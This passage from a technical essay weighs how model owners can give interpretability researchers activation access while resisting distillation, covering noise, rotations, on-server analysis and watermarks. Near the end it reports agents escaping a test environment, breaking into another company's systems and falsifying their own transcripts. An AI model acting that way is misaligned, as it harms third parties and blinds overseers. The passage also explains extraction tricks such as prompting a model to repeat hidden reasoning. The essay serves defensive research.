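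A defense like B4B, which adds noise as an account's coverage grows, would therefore add a lot of noise to these researchers' representations early on, since training a general-purpose dictionary requires text on a very wide range of topics. Because the noise depends on the account's whole history, it would also spoil later, narrower work from the same account, such as training a probe for one property. The researchers could open a second account for that work, but a copier would do the same.

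Restricting the research to one subject solves only part of the problem. Koriagin and colleagues still needed about 80 million activations (20,000 prompts) for mathematical text and 40 million (10,000 prompts) for Python code. A single-subject dictionary would also lack features that rarely or never appear in that subject, which could include the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

An owner who tests a data cap by how well autoencoders trained under it reconstruct activations would underestimate what researchers lose. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a version trained on 500 million. Reconstructions were only modestly worse at 5 million tokens than at 500 million. But in one set of tests on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely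 matched a feature in the 500-million-token version, rising to 29% at 50 million. Choosing activations for variety, instead of at random, gave features that an automatic rater could describe better in 79% of comparisons, so researchers have a reason to seek the variety that coverage penalties discourage.

### What a secret rotation breaks

If an account's secret transformation is a rotation $R$, the account receives $Rh$ instead of the activation $h$. Like the embedding customers' classifiers, a probe loses nothing, since the rotated weights $Rw$ give the same reading on $Rh$ that the weights $w$ give on $h$:

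$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh)=w\cdot h.$$

An autoencoder trained within the account can likewise use $W_eR^\top$ as its encoder instead of $W_e$, and $RW_d$ as its decoder instead of $W_d$, with the same feature values and the same length of reconstruction error. This holds only for rotations and other changes that preserve length, such as reordering the coordinates. The general affine transformations that Dubiński and colleagues tested may stretch some directions. A probe can still adapt to the stretching, but an autoencoder would use more of its features for the stretched directions and might learn a different dictionary.

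Researchers run into problems when they use something from one account in another. For example, a published dictionary might have a feature for French text along the direction (1, 0). The true activation (2, 1) gives that feature a value of 2. If the account's rotation turns the activation into (−1, 2), the feature's value becomes −1, which the autoencoder sets to zero, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the text isn't French.

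A second group that wants to replicate a finding can't check a published direction, so it has to repeat the whole training with its own account and compare results on shared prompts. Autoencoder features are hard to replicate even without a defense because they depend on the random seed used in training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a remedy that combines the features of several independently trained autoencoders. Groups with different rotations would have to align their coordinates before combining features, and a copier could use the same procedure to align its accounts. The owner therefore can't let researchers align their coordinates and prevent copiers from doing so by technical means alone.

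A rotation also breaks methods that use the model's output matrix $U$. As *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) explains, the logit lens multiplies an activation from a middle layer by this matrix to see which next words already score highly. If the activation $h$ has been rotated by $R$, the product is $URh$, which is meaningless without $R$. The owner could give each account its own corrected matrix, $UR^\top$, but a copier with two accounts could then compute the map between their coordinates from the two matrices, without sending any shared prompts. Researchers could instead train a translation from rotated activations to next words. That would work, but it would be harder to distinguish what the model had computed from what the translation had learned.

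### Patching, circuits and comparisons

Reading activations shows what a model represents, but a researcher has to change them to find out what the model uses. In *Qwen-Scope*, a model given an English prompt mixed Chinese into its answer, and a feature for Chinese text was highly active. When the Qwen team steered the model away from that feature's direction, the Chinese disappeared. Researchers can't run this kind of test if the model's owner only returns activation vectors, however accurate they are.

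If the owner allows writing, the researcher loses nothing to a rotation. The researcher sends the rotated direction $Rd$, and the service multiplies it by $R^\top$ before adding it. Noise matters more for patching, where the researcher sends back a whole vector and its errors pass through all the later layers. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) tested something close to this, in a system where several computers each run some of a model's layers and pass activations along. Adding noise to those activations severely damaged the generated text but only slightly reduced an attacker's success at reconstructing the user's prompt.

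*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) came to a similar conclusion after testing 1,536 ways of shaping the noise. None kept next-word predictions moderately accurate while also giving moderate protection against an attacker who tries to identify the prompt behind an activation. Both studies concern privacy, and a copier has an easier task than these attackers because they usually have only a single activation to work from.

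Noise should harm steering less, because the model's activation stays clean and only the direction $d$ comes from noisy data. Suppose a researcher estimates $d$ as the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text, the true difference has length 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. With 100 tokens of each kind, the estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the true direction. With 10,000 tokens of each kind, the similarity is above 0.99. The owner could also keep noise out of patching by copying clean activations inside its own system, so that the researcher specifies only which token and layer to copy from and to.

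Circuit tracing is much harder to provide for. Researchers use transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but learn to predict the output of one of the model's sublayers from its input. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain that the direct connections between the features of two transcoders become linear if the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed. The strength of a connection then depends on the overlap between a feature's output direction $d_i$ in one layer and another feature's input direction $e_j$ in a later one. With one rotation for the whole model, the overlap is unchanged. If each layer has its own rotation, $R_1$ and $R_2$, the researcher computes

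$$(R_2e_j)\cdot(R_1d_i),$$

which says nothing about the real connection.

Noise would also bias these connections, and more data can't remove the bias. In the simplest linear case, a researcher who fits an output to a noisy input with natural variance $s^2$ finds a slope that is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ times the true one. If the noise varies as much as the input does, the connection looks half as strong as it is. Circuit tracing also needs attention patterns and some of the weights, which a service that returns only activations doesn't provide. An owner who provided them would release much of the model.

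Crosscoders, which *Crosscoding Through Time* used, can compare two models even if each has its own rotation, because they learn one set of features with separate directions for each model. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's, or reusing an old probe on a new version, works only if the owner keeps the rotation the same for both. Subtraction also combines the noise from both models. If the noise in each activation has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 1.4, which would hide a change of 0.5 on any single token. Averaging over a thousand tokens would still show the change clearly.

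### Do the findings apply to the deployed model?

The losses so far make research harder or less precise. If a defense alters the model's behavior, researchers may instead make accurate measurements of the wrong model.

If the owner serves a retrained model to everyone, findings about it apply to what customers use, but some of them may be effects of the defense. Li and colleagues' protected teachers filled their reasoning with doubts and needless rechecks, and a researcher studying how such a model handles uncertainty could mistake those habits for part of its ordinary reasoning. The owner might also keep the original model for its own staff, and outsiders would then be studying a related model instead of the one the company uses internally.

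A relative can give good answers and still differ inside, and how much it differs depends on the training. In Duan's tests, 7-bit weights slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's predictions of ordinary text, yet 18.7% of its active features had changed enough to fail the survival test. Other changes leave more intact. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with half its weights removed. One of Google's public autoencoders, trained on the full model, left 1.1% of the variance in that model's activations unexplained, compared with 2.4% when the weights to remove were chosen by a careful method and 7.7% when they were chosen by a crude one. McDougall and colleagues adapted dictionaries from base models to chat versions by training them further, which usually requires replacing few features. None of these changes aimed to disguise the hidden layers. Training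 with that aim could do much more damage, but nobody has measured it.

Altering only some accounts is worse for research. The style steering that Ngo and Chattopadhyay proposed for suspected copiers can make a model start with a wrong method before solving the problem. A researcher whose broad traffic triggered the detector could report this as the model's natural behavior. The steering would also affect probe results. Khatri compared probes across pairs of runs and found that 12.9% of verdicts changed when the generated text differed, compared with at most 0.15% when it matched. Those text differences began with tiny rounding errors, whereas steering deliberately changes much more of the text.

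### Telling researchers without telling copiers

A similar dispute arose in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that silently limited the model's help with some AI research. The company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations (quoted in Willison, 2026), but the people affected were concentrated among those who study AI. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic withdrew it after the outcry (Willison, 2026). The safeguards concerned the model's answers, not its activations, but the reaction shows how quickly researchers lose trust in a system that may be altering their results.

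There is a reasonable case for secrecy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that the company would struggle to identify competitors among the many AI engineers who use its tools. Telling a copier that its account has been flagged also invites it to move to another one. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe copiers whose automatic systems switch routes when a company tries to block them.

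According to the same advisory, those copiers also test outputs for countermeasures, which limits what secrecy can achieve. An operation with thousands of accounts can send the same prompt through several and compare the replies, but a researcher with one account can't, and may publish a false result long before noticing the alteration. Silent alteration could therefore mislead honest users for longer than it misleads the copiers it targets.

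The owner can disclose the amount of noise, the rounding step and the presence of a rotation with little loss of protection, because a copier can often estimate them anyway. Researchers who know these facts can correct for them. In the probe example, noise makes the probe misread 18.6% of tokens in each class. If the probe labels 30% of all tokens as false statements, a researcher can calculate that the true share is about 18%, even without knowing which tokens the probe misread. The owner can keep the rotation itself and the detection rules secret.

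It is harder to disclose whether an account is receiving altered behavior, because a copier would benefit from knowing. An owner could promise named researchers never to secretly alter the model's behavior on their accounts, and give them the noise settings in writing. This would reveal little to anonymous customers, but its safety would depend on how reliably the owner could keep copiers from posing as researchers.

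## Would limits on access protect representations at a lower cost?

Distortion harms researchers as well as copiers, so it is justified only if the owner can't get similar protection by releasing less. A copier needs a vector for each token of a large and varied collection of text to use as training targets. A researcher often needs only the answer to a question, such as whether some direction separates true statements from false ones. Fitting a probe for that question on the last token of 5,000 labeled statements requires 5,000 vectors, which take up about 40 megabytes at 4,096 numbers each in 16-bit precision.

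Even a small request can be enough to copy a model. Liu and colleagues copied Clarifai's image encoder with 5,000 queries. A language model can do far more than that encoder, and nobody seems to have measured how many activations someone would need to copy one, so any cap on vectors would be a guess. But researchers don't need to keep the vectors, because the owner can do the computation and return only the result.

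### Running the analysis on the owner's servers

The researcher sends prompts, labels and code. The owner's computers run the model, apply the code to its activations and return the output. Probes, autoencoders and patching therefore work on activations with no added noise or rotation.

Much less data also leaves the owner's servers. The table assumes 320 million tokens, the most that Koriagin and colleagues needed for a dictionary of 128,000 features, and one layer of 4,096 numbers in 16-bit precision.

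| What the owner returns | Size |
|---|---|
| Every activation | 2.6 terabytes |
| The 50 strongest features on each token | 66 gigabytes |
| The finished dictionary | 2.1 gigabytes |
| One probe score for each token | 640 megabytes |
| One probe direction | 8 kilobytes |

The finished dictionary alone is of little use for distillation, because a student needs a target for each input and the dictionary contains none.

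Unrestricted code would defeat this arrangement, however. Suppose the owner returns only averages over many tokens. A copier can request the average $m_n$ over $n$ tokens, then the average $m_{n+1}$ over the same tokens plus one more. The activation of the added token is

$$h = (n+1)\,m_{n+1} - n\,m_n.$$

A cap on total output would limit this trick, since each recovered vector still takes up 8 kilobytes. The cap wouldn't stop a copier whose code trains the student on the owner's servers and exports only the finished weights. A student with a billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes, slightly less than the dictionary.

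The owner would therefore have to review the code or offer a fixed set of analyses, such as fitting a probe or patching activations from one run into another. Review takes expert time, and a fixed set limits researchers to methods the owner has already built. Nobody appears to have published a test of either approach against someone trying to distill the model.

### Returning scores, features or words

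A simpler service would run a probe and return its score, so the user would never have to see a vector. For example, Goodfire's reward-hacking probes detect whether an agent is gaming its tests.

If users can choose the probes, they can still recover the full vector from the scores. Let each row of a matrix $W$ be one probe direction, so that the scores on a token are $s = Wh$. If $h$ has 4,096 dimensions, a copier with scores for 4,096 independent directions can compute $h = W^{-1}s$. A limit of 100 directions per account wouldn't prevent this, because 41 accounts could send the same prompt and pool their scores. The owner would have to approve the probes or limit the total number of directions across all accounts.

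A few scores might also be valuable by themselves. A probe that detects whether the model represents an answer as correct would give a copier a good grader for reinforcement learning, much like the rubric-based grader that DeepSeek obtained by using Claude.

The values of the 50 strongest features on each token take up about a fortieth of the space of the activation, but, as explained earlier, anyone with the decoder matrix can rebuild most of the activation from them. Returning only the values of a few features that the researcher names in advance would be safer, but the researcher would miss any feature they hadn't thought to ask about.

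Text descriptions let researchers find things they weren't looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions from their natural language autoencoders became more informative throughout training on three Claude models. In their automated test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Those with the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

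However, the training rewards descriptions that let a second network rebuild the activation, and such descriptions may not be faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, which an outsider who receives only the text couldn't do. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A researcher could reasonably use the descriptions to form hypotheses and then ask the model's owner to run a patching experiment.

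The risk of copying depends on what the descriptions cover. Descriptions of a few tokens in a researcher's own prompts probably teach a student model little, but descriptions of every step in a hidden reasoning trace could reveal most of that trace. Javaheri and colleagues concluded that a defense is probably ineffective if it leaks enough for someone to reconstruct approximate traces. Their experiments didn't include descriptions of activations, but the same reasoning applies to those descriptions.

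A list of words takes less compute to produce than a description. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The original lens averages, over many positions in text, how small changes in an activation affect the model's later computation. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group and combines the matrices, mostly by discarding those from groups that give poor readouts. It still uses a single matrix per layer, so a service could run it on every token with little compute.

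Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses, though they describe the work as preliminary. The lens also filters out spurious words after the readout. If the model's owner ran that filter, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had removed something important.

### Caps and known researchers

For projects that need the raw vectors, the owner could cap how many each person receives. Caps on anonymous accounts wouldn't work, because one party can open many accounts. Anthropic found that one proxy network, a service that resells access to models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. With a cap of one million vectors per account, that network could collect 20 billion, more than *Gemma Scope* used for any of its autoencoders.

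The owner therefore needs to know who is requesting access. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often. A program that gave researchers activations would attract the same people and offer them more than those accounts do. Verifying a few dozen research groups by hand and signing contracts with them is feasible, but it favors well-known institutions over students and independent researchers.

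On-site supervision, as in OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, gives the owner the most control. Researchers can work with raw activations without taking them away, and can change their questions as they learn. But it requires secure facilities and staff time for every project, so few groups could take part.

### What providers deployed for text in 2026

The providers' recent defenses for reasoning text rely mainly on limits of this kind. The fullest account of Anthropic's measures is 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic protects reasoning because a copier learns more from it than from a summary. In Anthropic's tests, student models scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark after training on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 71.8% after training on summaries.

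Anthropic's first measure limits how customers can reuse reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit earlier parts of a conversation. Copiers had repeatedly made such edits to try to get the model to repeat its hidden reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organization that sends Claude Sonnet 5.5 a request can use the resulting reasoning.

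A two-stage classifier then looks for attempts to extract the reasoning in other ways, such as asking the model to translate its earlier thoughts into another language. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since September 24 it has also charged them for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

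Anthropic estimates that these measures cut harvested data by 90% to 99%, but that figure can include only the extraction the company detects. The estimate covers reasoning text, and Anthropic hasn't reported anything comparable for activations.

Limits on access also burden customers. According to 许, some developers had to update their software, and the classifier blocks some legitimate requests by mistake. If the false-positive rate applies to individual requests, the classifier could block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate ones. These mistakes would probably affect people who study how models reason more than other users, since they have more reason to ask about a model's earlier thoughts. Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from copiers.

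OpenAI has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a campaign that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or gaining direct access to stored conversations. O’Shei reports that OpenAI's interface now drops the hidden reasoning that follows any message a user edits. OpenAI also scans the instructions its models send to outside tools, because a model could leak its reasoning in them.

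An owner that doesn't expose activations has little to defend, because a prompt is unlikely to get a model to print the thousands of numbers in them accurately. Hidden reasoning is more exposed because it stays in the conversation for the model to build on, and a clever prompt may get the model to repeat it. If the owner does offer activations, a classifier like Anthropic's would be less useful for protecting them. A request to translate hidden reasoning looks suspicious, but a researcher and a copier would send the same request for layer 20 activations on the same web page. The owner would have to rely on the user's identity, the volume of requests and the kind of output it returns.

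### Marks that identify a student afterward

An owner could also accept some risk of copying and try to prove it later. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling for this purpose. The teacher favors tokens that leave a hidden statistical tendency in the student, instead of tokens that harm it.

At each step, the last two tokens and a secret key determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The teacher adds a multiple of the following score to each token's logit:

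$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\big),$$

where $q_t$ is a proxy student's probability for token $t$, $S$ is the green list, $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest, and $L$ is the total probability the proxy gives to green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives two green tokens 0.6 and 0.1 and another token 0.3. Then $L$ is 0.7, and the scores are 0.18 and 0.03 for the green tokens and −0.21 for the other one. An earlier watermark raised every green token equally, including words that hardly fit the sentence. This one mostly promotes words a student would plausibly write, so it does less damage to the text for the same strength of mark.

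To test a suspect model, the owner measures the average probability $g$ that it gives to green tokens over $n$ pieces of text. A model that never trained on the marked text should average about one half. The probability of a higher average arising by chance is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}.$$

If $g$ is 0.52, then $p$ is about 0.45 with 1,000 pieces of text and 0.0003 with 10,000. The owner can read the probabilities directly if the suspect model's weights are public. Otherwise, the owner has to query the model and count green tokens, which takes more samples to reach the same confidence.

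Xu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, dialogue and code. When they matched the two watermarks by the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K, $p$ was about 0.01 with the new watermark and 0.09 with the old one. The watermark weakened as the share of marked text in the student's training data fell. That test used a watermark so strong that the teacher scored only 52% on GSM8K, which customers would not accept. A copier could probably remove much of the watermark by having another model rewrite the text, because the green list depends on the exact preceding words.

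Marking activations would be harder. The copier trains a projection and then discards it, and that projection would absorb a constant mark. The student would average out marks that vary randomly from input to input. The owner would need a mark that the student's own layers learn, like the rotation watermark that Dziedzic and colleagues trained into an encoder. The owner would also need a way to read those layers in a model that a rival may keep private. Nobody appears to have tried this on a language model.

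Proof of copying is also only as useful as the remedies available. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, finds the trade-secret case against mass distillation weak, because copiers mostly receive the same kind of output as any legitimate customer. It adds that the case would be stronger if they obtained full nonpublic reasoning or token probabilities. By the same logic, activations released under a confidentiality agreement might have stronger legal protection than ordinary answers, at least where a court has power over the copier.

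### What the limits shut out

Limits work best when researchers know what they are looking for, but much interpretability research starts without a clear question. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved their lens after finding that some positions in the text contributed very noisy gradients. A researcher limited to a fixed set of tools that included the old lens would have received worse readouts and might not have found out why.

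Researchers can do some exploratory work on open models, then ask the owner of a closed model to run the finished method. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code and a demonstration on an open Qwen model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did much the same for their descriptions. This approach would suit methods that carry over between models. It would be least useful for studying behavior that appears only in the strongest closed models, because researchers would have no equivalent open model to develop the method on.

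Limits on access also let the owner control what outsiders can find. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an investigation into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days on site at OpenAI. They worked mainly from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written.

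The agents had researched how to falsify those transcripts, and METR found successful, small-scale falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. Activations might have provided a check on the text, but METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

Henry's account doesn't indicate that OpenAI refused a request for activations, and he accepts that current tools struggle with long episodes like this one. But even with six days on site, the investigators could examine only what OpenAI made available. Analysis on the owner's servers would have the same weakness unless the owner agreed in advance which models the analysis would cover and how long it would keep them available.

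Researchers would also need to know that the service runs the model the public uses. They could partly check this by having the server compute next-token probabilities for a set of prompts and comparing them with the answers that ordinary customers receive. The check wouldn't work for a model the company uses only internally, like the one METR couldn't query.
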